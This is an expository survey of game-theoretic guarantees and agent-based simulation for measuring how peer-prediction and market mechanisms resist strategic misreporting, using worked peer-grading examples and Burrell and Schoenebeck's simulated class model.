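# Agent-based simulation as a test of how mechanisms withstand strategic behaviour

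## Mechanisms, strategy profiles and what theorems leave untested

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome, such as bids into a sale, ratings into a seller's score, or classmates' marks into a course grade. The people reporting usually care about the outcome, so some will misreport if they expect to gain by it. Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies such rules, deals with misreporting mainly by proof. A typical theorem shows that honest reporting is stable under certain assumptions. Agent-based simulation is a rougher method, in which a researcher programs a population of honest and dishonest participants, runs the rules on their reports, and records who gains and whether the output is still good. How much the simulation adds depends on what the proofs already cover, as one small case shows.

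### Output agreement

In a large online course, the staff cannot read every essay, so students grade one another. The staff then need a way to give credit for careful grading without knowing the right grades. Peer prediction rewards people for their reports by comparing them with other people's reports when nobody can check the truth. Under its simplest rule, output agreement, two graders of the same essay each receive 1 if their reports match and 0 if they differ, in money or course credit.

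Suppose each grader privately finds an essay either good or weak. This impression is the grader's signal. A strategy is a rule that turns the signal into a report, such as "report what I saw", "always say good" or "say the opposite of what I saw". A truthful agent follows the first rule, and a strategic agent follows any other, whether or not doing so increases its reward. The strategy profile lists who uses which strategy. If graders are interchangeable, the profile only needs to record how many use each one.

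*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example distribution that can be applied to two essay graders. Both find an essay good with probability 0.40, both find it weak with probability 0.30, and they disagree the rest of the time, 0.15 each way, so each grader finds 55% of essays good. If everyone is truthful, a grader's report matches a peer's 70% of the time, for an expected payment of 0.70. A grader who alone switches to always saying "good" earns 0.55, and one who alone reports the opposite of what they find earns 0.30. No grader can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes the all-truthful profile an equilibrium.

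Another equilibrium is for everybody to always say "good". Every pair then matches and everyone earns 1, while a lone grader who goes back to reporting honestly earns only 0.55. So the equilibrium that earns students the most is one in which the reports carry no information about the essays.

### What each kind of theorem covers

E(F, G) denotes a grader's expected payment when the grader uses strategy F and the peer uses strategy G, and T denotes truthful reporting. Authors use the labels below with small variations, but the differences in what each label covers are fairly stable.

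A mechanism is truthful, in the basic sense, if E(T, T) is at least E(F, T) for every F. The theorem covers only the profile where everybody is honest, and shows that one person cannot gain by leaving it alone. Output agreement is truthful under a condition that Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) call self-dominance in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, which means that whatever a grader saw, a peer is more likely to have seen the same thing than any particular other thing. The example meets the condition, since when a grader saw weak work, a peer also saw weak work two times in three. The theorem places no limit on what "everybody says good" can pay. For the simplest setting (two people, one task, two signals), Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that any rule of this type with a truthful equilibrium also has an uninformative one that pays more.

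Strong truthfulness also compares honesty with those other profiles. In Shnayder and colleagues' definition, the expected payment when both people are honest, E(T, T), must be at least E(F, G) for every pair of strategies F and G, with equality only if both people relabel the signals in the same way, for instance by swapping "good" and "weak". Other authors compare truthful payments only with payments in other equilibria. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a strongly truthful rule for two signals. Each grader marks several essays. A pair earns 1 if their reports match on an essay they share, and loses 1 if their reports on two different essays match. If everyone always says "good", the penalty cancels the reward and the expected payment is 1 − 1 = 0. Honest graders match on a shared essay with probability 0.70 and on two unrelated essays with probability 0.505, so they earn 0.195 on average.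 Shnayder and colleagues also define a slightly weaker property, informed truthfulness, under which no profile pays more than honesty, and any profile in which someone ignores their signal pays strictly less.

Neither property determines a grader's best strategy when others misreport. Suppose a share q of the other graders invert their reports, giving the opposite of what they saw. Under the bonus-and-penalty rule, an honest grader expects 0.195 from an honest peer and −0.195 from an inverter, or 0.195 × (1 − 2q) on average. Once more than half the others invert, an honest grader expects to lose money and could expect to make money by inverting too. The rule is still strongly truthful, because no strategy profile as a whole pays more than the honest one.

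Dominant-strategy truthfulness removes that weakness. It requires E(T, G) to be at least E(F, G) for every F and every G, so honesty is a best choice whatever the others do. For years the known rules of this kind needed infinitely many tasks per person. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) reduced the number to twice the number of possible answers, or four tasks for a yes-or-no question. Its rule splits the shared tasks into two halves and, for each half, builds a table of how often one person reported x when the other reported y. The payment depends on the product of the two tables' determinants. In expectation that product is a square, so inverting one's answers flips the sign of both determinants and leaves the expected payment unchanged.

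Kong's theorem covers every profile of reporting strategies, provided that the tasks look alike in advance and each person uses the same strategy on all of them. Honesty is strictly better than other strategies (relabelling aside) only for someone who believes that at least one informative peer is honest. The analysis also assumes that getting a signal takes no effort. Kong notes that no such rule can make people work for their signals when nobody else does.

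### Where the guarantees stop

Real populations rarely match any of the strategy profiles that the weaker theorems examine. Under plain output agreement, if a share q of the other graders always say good and the rest are honest, a grader who saw weak work and says so matches with probability (1 − q) × 2/3. Saying good instead matches with probability q + (1 − q) × 1/3. The two are equal at q = 1/4. Below that threshold honesty earns more, and above it even a grader with no wish to cheat earns more by calling weak work good. The equilibrium theorem is correct but does not locate this threshold. The bonus-and-penalty rule has no such threshold for constant reports, since a peer who always says good contributes zero whatever the grader does, but it does have one for inverters, at a half. Whether honesty earns more therefore depends on which misreport is in the population as well as on how common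 it is.

When a mechanism has several equilibria, it is unclear which one a class would settle into. Shnayder and colleagues say the experimental evidence is mixed on whether people drift toward the uninformative equilibria, though they find the evidence that it matters compelling.

The assumptions can also fail in ordinary settings, such as a course where most essays are decent. Suppose two graders both see good work with probability 0.80, both see weak work with probability 0.04, and disagree otherwise, which is a mild skew for a graded course. A grader who sees weak work should then believe with probability 2/3 that the peer saw good work. If the other graders are honest, always reporting "good" earns 0.88 and honest reporting earns 0.84, so the honest profile is no longer an equilibrium.

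With more than two grades the bonus-and-penalty rule needs a condition of its own, that seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely in a peer. Adjacent grades break it. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5 has reason to expect a 2 from somebody else, and graders can then profit by agreeing to report 1 whenever they see a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked the condition on 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from a large online course provider. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. (They had only the reports to go on, and took these as a reasonable stand-in for what graders really thought.)

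Another assumption is that people value each extra point equally. Zhang and colleagues point out that students care about letter grades, and that employers often pay bonuses above a threshold. They examine the peer truth serum, which scores a match as one divided by the report's frequency, so matches on rarer reports score higher. In the class of mostly decent essays, a match on "weak" scores about 8.3 and a match on "good" about 1.1. Honest grading has the higher average score, 1.24 against 1.00 for always saying "weak". But on any single essay, an honest grader has a 0.04 probability of getting the high score, compared with 0.12 for a grader who always says "weak", so someone who needs a top score does better by lying.

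Too little data causes a different failure. In a typical course, a student grades three to six essays per assignment, over about ten assignments. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested Kong's rule in a simulated class with grades from 0 to 10 and four essays per grader. The theorem requires 22 tasks. With four, each 11-by-11 table holds at most two counts, so its determinant is zero and the rule pays every student nothing. To get nonzero payments, they had to collapse the eleven grades to two and put students into groups of four who all graded the same four essays. Those changes by themselves reduce the effect of many kinds of misreporting, which made the comparison with other rules unfair, so they left that comparison out of their main results.

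A designer might still hope to choose the rule with the best theoretical guarantee. Burrell and Schoenebeck collected the guarantees for a set of well-known rules, four of which appear below. The pairing rule, from Schoenebeck and Yu's *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), extends the bonus-and-penalty idea by scoring how much more often two reports occur together on the same task than on different tasks.

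| Rule | Guarantee | Assumption about signals |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Truthful equilibrium | A peer is most likely to have seen what I saw |
| Peer truth serum | Equilibrium in "helpful" reports: honest if the published frequencies are close to the grader's beliefs, and otherwise never shifted toward an over-represented report | Seeing a grade raises its probability in a peer by a larger factor than any other grade's |
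| Pairing rule | Approximately strongly truthful | Each signal leads to a different forecast of the peer's signal |
| Kong's determinant rule | Dominantly truthful | Each person has a peer for whom the table of joint signal probabilities has a non-zero determinant |

The last two rows show why this comparison doesn't rank the rules. Dominance is the stronger guarantee, but with three or more signals it requires a stronger assumption, a non-zero determinant. For example, if the forecast after a "middling" signal lies exactly halfway between the forecasts after "good" and "weak", all three forecasts differ but the determinant is zero. The pairing rule's guarantee is weaker and only approximate, but it holds in more situations. Which rule better resists misreporting in a given class therefore depends on how that class behaves, and in Burrell and Schoenebeck's experiments the theoretical guarantee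 was a noisy predictor of that resistance.

### Equilibria that tolerate faults and coalitions

An ordinary equilibrium covers only lone deviations from one profile, and several game theorists have strengthened the definition. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) allows for up to k "faulty" players, who may do anything, whether from error, malice or unusual preferences. A profile is a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium if every non-faulty player still does best by sticking to it, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. At k = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium. At k = n − 1, with n players, each player's strategy must be at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do.

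In the first example above, suppose a class has 101 students and each grader is paired with a random classmate who marked the same essay. For a grader who saw weak work, the worst case is faulty classmates who always report "good", and honest reporting remains a best response with up to 25 of them. At 25 the two reports have the same expected payoff, which the definition permits. For a grader who saw good work, honesty remains a best response with up to 31 classmates who always report "weak". Honest reporting is therefore a 25-fault-tolerant equilibrium.

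Nash equilibrium considers only players who deviate alone, so it doesn't rule out gains from deviating as a group. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the others get nothing. In every other case, everybody gets nothing. All picking 0 is an equilibrium, but any pair can gain by switching to 1 together. A profile is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating from it. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make the remaining players worse off, whatever the group does. Halpern illustrates immunity with a bargaining table where everyone gets 2 if all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so the profile in which all stay is resilient to coalitions of every size, but it is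 not even 1-immune, because a single departure leaves everyone else with 0. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium is both k-resilient and t-immune.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) formally defines resilience and immunity, allowing coalition members to talk and pool their private information. Honest reporting under output agreement fails resilience against a coalition of two and immunity against a single deviator. Two graders who disagree about an essay they share can both gain by comparing notes and filing whichever grade a third grader is more likely to give, because they then match each other for certain and do no worse against anyone else. One grader in the class of 101 who reports the opposite of what they saw lowers each honest classmate's expected payment from 0.700 to 0.696.

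That second failure is tiny, but under the definition it counts the same as a collapse. One version of the definition allows deviators to gain up to a set tolerance, but someone still has to choose the tolerance and do the calculation. Halpern also notes that robust equilibria do not exist in general beyond the ordinary case of k = 1 and t = 0, which means that many mechanisms have none.

Much of this theory also concerns what a designer could build. Eliaz proves that, in a setting where the players know one another's preferences, each choice rule that meets two technical conditions can be implemented by some game if there are at least three players and k is below n/2 − 1. This result is useful to someone designing a mechanism from scratch, but it does not tell a course that already uses a payment rule how many careless graders that rule can tolerate.

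That would require checking the rule against every possible group of deviators and every strategy they might use. The 25 above took only a few lines because there were two signals, one payment per essay and an obvious worst case. In *A simulation framework for measuring robustness of incentive mechanisms*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) object that fault tolerance and (k, t)-robustness characterise robust equilibria without offering a way to measure them. They define a general measure, the largest share of invaders, playing any strategies, at which the intended strategy still earns the highest payoff. They judge it infeasible to compute because it involves infinite populations, a continuum of invading strategies and possibly a great many players. Instead, they simulate a finite population against one named strategy at a time, partly because attackers on real rating systems tend to use a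 handful of known tricks. A bound that holds against every conceivable behaviour may be far lower than the number of ordinary misreporters a system could withstand.

### What simulation trades away

An agent-based model specifies what each simulated participant knows and how each one behaves, then computes the joint outcome. The participants can differ from one another and need not be at an equilibrium. In a model of peer grading, for example, students can differ in bias and effort, grade four essays each on an eleven-point scale, and follow a mixture of reporting habits. The simulation then applies the payment rule in the form the course would use, including details that a theorem normally leaves out, such as how the rule estimates frequencies from sparse data. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2025) argue in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that analysts can write down a solvable game only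 for artificial settings or highly stylised versions of real ones, and that a simulator can include the complications they would otherwise drop.

Simulations cover fewer strategies than theorems do. Kong's theorem holds against every reporting strategy that a person could apply across the tasks, including ones nobody has thought of. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated six simple strategies, chosen because students might plausibly use them, and a mechanism that does well against those six could still fail badly against a seventh. Their results also depend on a particular model of how graders form opinions, whereas a theorem usually needs only a few conditions on the signals. Wellman and colleagues add that agent-based modelling alone is "too flexible", because with enough freedom over how the agents behave a modeller can get almost any outcome. They propose applying game theory after the simulation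 and giving weight to the outcomes that would follow if participants chose their strategies with some degree of rationality.

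## Choosing a measure of robustness

Each run of a simulated payment rule produces a payment for every participant and any grade or decision the rule leads to. A researcher repeats the simulation with many mixes of honest and dishonest participants, then summarises the results in a few numbers to compare rules. The usual measures are deviation gain, which is how much one more participant would gain by misreporting; tipping share, which is the share of participants who must misreport before misreporting pays more than honesty; and loss of output quality, which is how much worse the grades or decisions become. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another.

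### Definitions

Let u(S, q) be the expected payment to a participant who uses strategy S when a share q of the other participants use some misreport M and the rest use truthful reporting, T. The deviation gain from M is

D(q) = u(M, q) − u(T, q).

A positive value means that an honest participant would earn more by joining the misreporters. Game theorists usually consider the best available strategy instead of a single strategy M. Wellman and colleagues define a player's regret as the highest payoff the player could get by switching, minus the payoff from the current strategy. The regret of a profile is the largest regret of any player. A profile with regret ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when ε = 0.

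The tipping share q* is the smallest q at which D(q) reaches zero. If each payment depends on one randomly chosen peer, D(q) is a straight line, and four payments determine where it crosses zero. With E(F, G) again standing for the expected payment to someone who uses F when the peer uses G,

q* = A / (A + B), where A = E(T, T) − E(M, T) and B = E(M, M) − E(T, M).

A is how much more honesty earns than the misreport among honest peers, and B is how much more the misreport earns than honesty among fellow misreporters. If A is positive and B is zero or negative, honesty stays ahead in every population that still has some honest peers. The tipping share is known in evolutionary game theory as the invasion barrier. *Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Games with Fuzzy Payoffs* (2015) reviews a definition in which a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any invading strategy as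 long as the invading group's share of the population is below the barrier. Each invading strategy has its own barrier, so a rule has a separate tipping share for each kind of misreport.

Loss of output quality is

L(q) = Q(0) − Q(q),

where Q scores the result that the mechanism exists to produce, for instance by the probability that a published grade is right. The comparison is with a fully honest population, since honest graders make mistakes too. Payments need not enter into Q at all. A researcher can also look for the share of misreporters at which the output fails, which is a second tipping share and generally a different number from q*.

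### Output agreement by hand

The two-state setting used here comes from *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes). An essay is in state 0 (weak) or state 1 (good) with equal probability. Each grader independently gets signal 1 with probability 0.2 if the state is 0, and with probability 0.9 if the state is 1. A grader gets signal 1 with overall probability (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. Two graders both get signal 1 with probability (0.2² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.425, and both get signal 0 with probability (0.8² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.325.

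Under output agreement, two truthful graders therefore each expect 0.425 + 0.325 = 0.75. A truthful grader whose peer always says 1 matches whenever the truthful grader sees a 1, which gives 0.55. A grader who always says 1 also earns 0.55 against a truthful peer, and earns 1 against a peer who does the same. If a share q of the others always say 1, then

u(T, q) = 0.75(1 − q) + 0.55q = 0.75 − 0.20q,

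u(always 1, q) = 0.55(1 − q) + q = 0.55 + 0.45q.

The deviation gain is D(q) = 0.65q − 0.20. In an honest class a lone misreporter loses 0.20, and the two strategies earn the same at q* = 0.20/0.65, or about 31%. For "always say 0", a truthful grader earns 0.45 against a peer who misreports, so honesty earns 0.75 − 0.30q and the misreport earns 0.45 + 0.55q. The tipping share is 0.30/0.85, or about 35%. It is a little higher because 0 is the rarer signal and so a worse guess at what an honest peer will report.

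The regret of a mixed profile can mislead someone who wants to know whether honest graders will defect. When 10% of the class always says 1, the profile's regret is 0.135, but that is what a misreporter would gain by turning honest. The useful number for that question is D(q) with its sign, which is −0.135 here.

Both tipping shares also depend on the misreporters all giving the same answer. If half of them always say 1 and half always say 0, honesty earns 0.75 − 0.25q, "always 1" earns 0.55 − 0.05q and "always 0" earns 0.45 + 0.05q. Honesty earns the most until q = 1, where all three are equal. So a class in which 60% of students ignore the essays would still reward honest grading, as long as those students had not settled on a common answer.

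### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's bonus-and-penalty rule also deducts 1 for a match on unrelated essays. Two honest graders match on unrelated essays with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so each expects 0.75 − 0.505 = 0.245. A constant reporter expects 0, and so does anyone paired with one. Honest graders therefore expect 0.245(1 − q), which is more than constant reporters expect unless every grader is a constant reporter, in which case both expect 0.

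That result holds only for constant reports. Graders who invert their signals bring the tipping share of this rule down to a half, as described in the previous section. A theorem in *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) covers arbitrary misreports under a generalised form of the rule, in a setting where people submit trained classifiers instead of grades. With a share γ of adversaries, participants still do better by being honest if (1 − γ)/γ is larger than a ratio that compares the best possible classifier with the ones honest participants hold. The tipping share therefore also depends on how good the honest reports are. If the honest participants' classifiers are as good as the best possible one, the ratio is 1 and the rule tolerates any share of adversaries below half. If the ratio is 1.5, it tolerates any share below 40%.

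### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the course publishes the majority verdict on each essay, and a very large number of graders mark each one. If a share q of graders always say 1, the fraction of 1s on a weak essay is 0.2 + 0.8q. Once q exceeds 37.5%, this fraction is above one half, so the majority verdict is "good" for every essay and is correct half the time. If the misreporters always say 0, the majority verdict on good essays becomes wrong when their share passes about 44%. A more realistic course has perhaps three graders per essay, drawn at random from the class. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for both cases, next to the deviation gain from "always say 1" under each payment rule.

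| Share always saying 1 | Gain, output agreement | Gain, bonus-and-penalty | Verdicts right, very large crowd | Verdicts right, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.200 | −0.245 | 100% | 93% |
| 20% | −0.070 | −0.196 | 100% | 84% |
| 35% | +0.028 | −0.159 | 100% | 76% |
| 50% | +0.125 | −0.123 | 50% | 67% |

When 35% of graders misreport under output agreement, misreporting earns more than honesty, but a very large crowd's verdicts are still all correct. A researcher who looked only at the verdicts would miss that every honest grader has a reason to misreport, and that the verdicts will fail once a few more do. When 50% misreport under the bonus-and-penalty rule, honesty earns clearly more than misreporting, yet the same crowd passes every weak essay. With three graders the harm starts much earlier: when 20% misreport, the panel loses nine percentage points of accuracy under either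 rule, although neither rule rewards misreporting at that share.

One reason a student might misreport for a lower payment is that honest reporting takes effort, which the payments above ignore. Suppose the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.10 in payment, and always saying 1 takes no effort. Under output agreement, the tipping share falls from 31% to 0.10/0.65, or about 15%. Under the bonus-and-penalty rule, honesty previously always paid, but now stops paying at about 59%. A designer with the budget to scale up the payments can move both figures back toward their original values.

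Other participants want something that the payments don't include. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, design payment rules for a crowd that mixes self-interested people with adversaries who may collude to disrupt the system. An adversary's deviation gain is irrelevant here, because payment isn't the motive. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) goes further and states its goal entirely in terms of output. Some workers rate items reliably and the others may do anything. The manager, who can check a few items by hand, wants to keep almost all the good items and let through only a small proportion of bad ones.

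Heavy misreporting can also do little harm. *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) simulates markets in which traders exchange bundles of goods and can gain by understating what a purchase is worth to them or overstating what they need for a sale. Under one payment rule, traders in one scenario settled on distorting their values by 28.7%, and the market still achieved 97.4% of the possible gains from trade. When low-, middle- and high-value traders could each choose their own distortion, the average hardly changed, at 27.2%, but the market achieved only 81.1% of the possible gains. A likely reason is that unequal distortions change the order of the bids more than equal ones do.

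### What counts as output

The choice of Q can matter as much as the choice among the three measures. Peer grading has at least two outputs, the essay's grade and the graders' own credit. If a rule pays everyone 1 whatever they report, the deviation gain is zero in every population, but the credit does not reflect how well anyone graded. For this reason Burrell and Schoenebeck separately measure how closely payments follow the quality of each student's reports, which they call measurement integrity. They emphasise fairness after the fact, because a student who receives an A with 80% probability and an F with 20% has not received the equivalent of a B.

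Zhang and colleagues use a related measure, sensitivity, which is the rate at which a grader's expected score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that measurement integrity and sensitivity sometimes give identical comparisons. In its simplest example, two workers compete for a prize, and the prize needed to draw out a given effort is inversely proportional to either measure. A third metric, the share of assignments that staff must check themselves, had led to the opposite conclusion about whether peer prediction helps at all. Xu and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumptions behind the third metric, including a model in which graders choose only between high and low effort.

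Any summary of output quality can also hide the error that users care about. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) simulates agents that report probabilities to a system, which pools them and compares the result with a threshold before raising an alarm. The paper measures the damage from strategic reporting by the price of anarchy, which compares the outcome of self-interested behaviour with the best achievable outcome. That figure stayed at 12.8 as the threshold moved from 0.1 to 0.9, while the false-negative rate rose from 0.013 to 0.712 and the false-positive rate fell from 0.190 to zero. The constant ratio is good news about incentives, but it would not help a hospital choose a threshold.

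### Payoff or rank

The gains so far are measured in expected payment, which is the right unit if participants are paid in proportion to their scores. Xu and colleagues call this a linear payment scheme and contrast it with a tournament, where the organiser ranks the scores and pays a fixed amount for each place. Grading on a curve is also a tournament, and a pass mark is a simpler nonlinear scheme.

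In the two-state example, the sign of the deviation gain depends on the unit. Suppose two graders mark the same two essays under the bonus-and-penalty rule, each essay serves once as the shared essay and once as the unrelated one, and the two scores are averaged. A grader who gives both essays the same report always scores 0, because every bonus cancels a penalty. An honest grader scores 1 when the two graders see the same difference between the essays, which has probability 2 × 0.325 × 0.425 = 0.276, and −1 when they see opposite differences, which has probability 2 × 0.125² = 0.031. Otherwise the honest score is 0, so its average is 0.245, as before. If students pass as long as their score isn't negative, honest graders pass 96.9% of the time and constant reporters always pass. The deviation gain from "always say 1" is therefore −0.245 in points and +0.031 in the probability of passing.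 Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of case to show that the rule's guarantee fails for people who care mainly about avoiding the worst score.

Rank makes it possible to compare rules that pay on different scales, and Burrell and Schoenebeck use it this way. But it leaves out incentives that a whole class shares. If every grader under output agreement switches from honesty to always reporting 1, the average payment rises from 0.75 to 1 but nobody's rank improves. A class graded on a curve has no reason to make that switch together, but paid workers would earn more by doing so, and that incentive would not show up in a study of ranks.

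Some rules make the choice of unit less important. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, ask people to rank items and pay each person according to how many pairs of items a randomly chosen peer ordered the same way. They assume, roughly, that everybody is more likely to perceive two items in their true order than in the reverse order. If the others are honest, an honest ranking is then at least as likely as any other to reach any given payment threshold. The deviation gain is therefore zero or negative however people value money, as long as they prefer more to less. This result does not quite extend to grading on a curve, because a misreport changes the peer's payment as well as one's own, and rank depends on both.

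This kind of guarantee can reduce the quality of the output. Zhang and colleagues show that any truthful rule with bounded scores gains the guarantee if the organiser replaces each score with a lottery ticket for a single prize, with better odds for higher scores. For a score that averages agreement over 100 questions, the lottery would cut sensitivity by a factor of ten. Chen and colleagues report no such loss. Their rule had the highest normalised sensitivity of those they tested, both on simulated rankings and on real sushi preferences.

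### Average or worst case

Even when the rule and everyone's behaviour are fixed, the gain from deviating depends on how much the participant knows when choosing a report. In the two-state example with everyone honest under output agreement, a grader who has seen only their own signal can't gain by lying, so the regret is 0. If the grader learned the peer's report before filing their own, they could gain 1 by switching whenever the two disagreed, which happens 25% of the time. The expected regret after the fact is therefore 0.25, and the worst-case regret is 1, the largest that the rule allows. The right figure is 0 for graders who work alone, and the larger ones become relevant if graders can compare notes.

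*Games and Meta-Games* (2015) describes worst-case regret after the fact as the most widely used of these measures, but criticises it as too conservative for markets where some regrets are bound to be large, because it describes only a rare and massive loss. Another advantage of averages is that researchers can estimate them from data. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) defines a mechanism as approximately truthful if no fixed misreport gains more than γ on average over the population, and shows how to calculate from samples a bound on γ that holds with a chosen probability.

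Lubin and Parkes tested whether either kind of summary predicts behaviour. In their markets, the standard payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy would run at a deficit. The alternatives share out a limited surplus as discounts, and a trader's regret is the amount by which their discount falls short of the one under the standard rule. The Threshold rule minimises the largest regret. The Small rule pays discounts in full, starting with the traders owed least, until the surplus runs out. With honest bids, the largest regret in a market averaged 0.10 of the surplus under Threshold and 0.35 under Small, which had the highest figure of the seven rules that shared out the surplus. Total regret was 0.59 under both rules.

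Lubin and Parkes then let the simulated traders adjust their bids until no one wanted to change. Traders distorted their values by at most 0.3% under Small, with almost no loss of gains from trade, and by 11% to 29% under Threshold. Small leaves most traders with nothing to gain, and the few who could gain a lot risk losing a profitable trade if they overreach. Under Threshold, many traders can gain something, and they lose less if an attempt fails. Across 54 combinations of rule, scenario and model, the largest regret had almost no correlation with the efficiency of the final market (0.02). The distance between a rule's whole distribution of payoffs and that of the standard rule correlated better with efficiency, though only modestly (−0.38). These equilibria are approximate because each trader could only scale all their values by a common factor, but the gap between the two rules is too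 large for this to explain.

Averaging over populations has the same problem. For "always say 1" under output agreement, the mean of D(q) is +0.125 over all shares from 0 to 100%, which makes the rule look vulnerable, but −0.10 over shares up to 30%, which makes it look sound. Burrell and Schoenebeck's summary score for each rule averages over every strategy they tried and over classes with 10 to 90 misreporters in 100, though they acknowledge that some of those classes are unlikely to form. Plotting D(q) and L(q) against q avoids choosing the weights and shows how close a plausible class comes to either tipping share.

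## Modelling what participants know and how they misreport

The deviation gains calculated by hand above involved two possible signals and misreporters who always gave the same answer. Simulating a class takes more detail, because the researcher has to specify what each participant sees, how reliable that view is, and which rule turns it into a report. Burrell and Schoenebeck's model of peer grading is small enough to describe in full, and data on real graders support some of its parts better than others.

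### How a simulated student forms an opinion

In Burrell and Schoenebeck's model, every student submits one piece of work per assignment and grades four randomly assigned submissions from classmates. A student forms an opinion of a submission in four steps.

1. The submission gets a true score, a whole number from 0 to 10 drawn from the distribution Binomial(10, 0.7). This is the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The average is 7, the variance is 2.1, and 62% of submissions score 7, 8 or 9.
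2. Each grader has a personal bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A grader with a bias of −0.9 tends to mark everything about a point too low.
3. Each grader has an effort level λ, drawn evenly from the range 0 to 2. The grader takes 1 + X looks at a submission, where X is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.
4. Each look yields a draw from Binomial(10, p), where p is the true score plus the bias, divided by 10. (If the sum falls below 0 or above 10, the model moves it to the nearest end of the scale.) The signal is the average of the looks, rounded to a whole number.

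Suppose a student with a bias of −0.9 and an effort level of 1.2 grades an essay whose true score is 7. Each look is a draw from Binomial(10, 0.61), with an average of 6.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. The student takes three looks, which happens 22% of the time at this effort level, and gets 4, 7 and 5. The average is 5.33, so the signal is 5. A second grader with a bias of +0.5 takes one look at the same essay and gets 9. Their reports can differ by four points even if both graders are honest.

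Across the class, graders take two looks on average, and 43% of signals come from a single look. Students in this model don't choose their effort, and effort doesn't reduce their payoff. *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms* (Burrell, 2023) also uses a simpler version with two types of student, one taking three looks and the other taking one.

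Much of the structure follows *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Huang and colleagues, 2013), which analysed 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a design course on the online teaching platform Coursera. Staff had graded a few submissions per assignment, and about 160 students had marked each of these. In the first run, the course's method of taking the median of four peer grades had a root mean squared error of 7.95 percentage points against the consensus of those students. Correcting for graders' bias and reliability cut the error to 5.30 points, and correcting for bias alone achieved 95% of that reduction.

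Piech and colleagues also found that the best and worst submissions were the easiest to grade, and that those one standard deviation below the mean were the hardest. The binomial looks reproduce this pattern. In the model, a submission one standard deviation below the mean has a true score of about 5.5, where the variance of a single look is 2.47, close to the maximum of 2.5. At a true score of 9, the variance is 0.9.

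Other findings from the same data don't fit the model. Students who graded unusually fast were unreliable and slightly generous, whereas the model draws effort and bias independently. Students who did well on the homework were generally more reliable graders. The strongest students marked the weakest work down, and the weakest students marked the strongest work up, so a grader's bias depended on whose work it was. Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013) found that students rated work from their own country 3.6% higher than work from elsewhere. Bias may also be less stable than the model assumes when it fixes each grader's bias for a simulated semester. Piech and colleagues' estimates of a grader's bias on consecutive assignments had a correlation of only 0.33, though some of that instability must be estimation noise, since each estimate rests on four or five grades.

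True grades also vary less in the simulated class than in some real ones. Their variance is 2.1 in the model, but it ranged from 2.9 to 5.0 on the same scale over four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, which Burrell and Schoenebeck also studied. The less true grades vary, the more easily a student can guess what classmates will report without reading anything.

### The model that the mechanism uses

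Some payment rules estimate each grader's bias and each submission's true score before they pay anyone. To do this they need a model of their own. Burrell and Schoenebeck give these rules a version of PG1, the simplest model of bias and reliability in Piech and colleagues' paper:

- true score ~ Normal(7, 2.1), where the second number is the variance
- bias ~ Normal(0, 1)
- reliability τ ~ Gamma(10/1.05, 10), with an average of 1/1.05
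- signal ~ Normal(true score + bias, 1/τ)

Good estimates of the true scores and of the graders' biases depend on each other, so the procedure starts from average values and repeats three updates until the estimated scores stop changing. It estimates each true score from the bias-corrected reports and the class mean, giving more weight to reliable graders. It then estimates each grader's bias and reliability from the gaps between their reports and those scores. Because each grader submits only four reports, the procedure infers a bias smaller than the observed gap, about −0.71 for a grader of average reliability whose reports run 0.9 below the estimated scores.

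If the simulation also generated its data from PG1, the mechanism would have the exact formula behind every grade, which no real course has. Burrell and Schoenebeck give this as one reason for writing a separate model. The other two are that real grades come in whole steps while PG1 is continuous, and that nearly all peer prediction rules need a fixed list of possible reports. The mismatch between the models can distort the estimates of graders' biases. Suppose a grader with a bias of +1 marks a perfect essay. In the generating model, every look gives exactly 10, because the scale ends there. Under PG1 the signal should be around 11, so a signal of 10 leads the estimator to understate the grader's generosity.

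The separation is only partial, though, because PG1's settings match the simulated class in the mean and variance of true scores, the distribution of biases and the average reliability. A designer would have to estimate these from past courses, so the simulated mechanisms probably have more accurate settings than a deployed one would, at least in its first semester.

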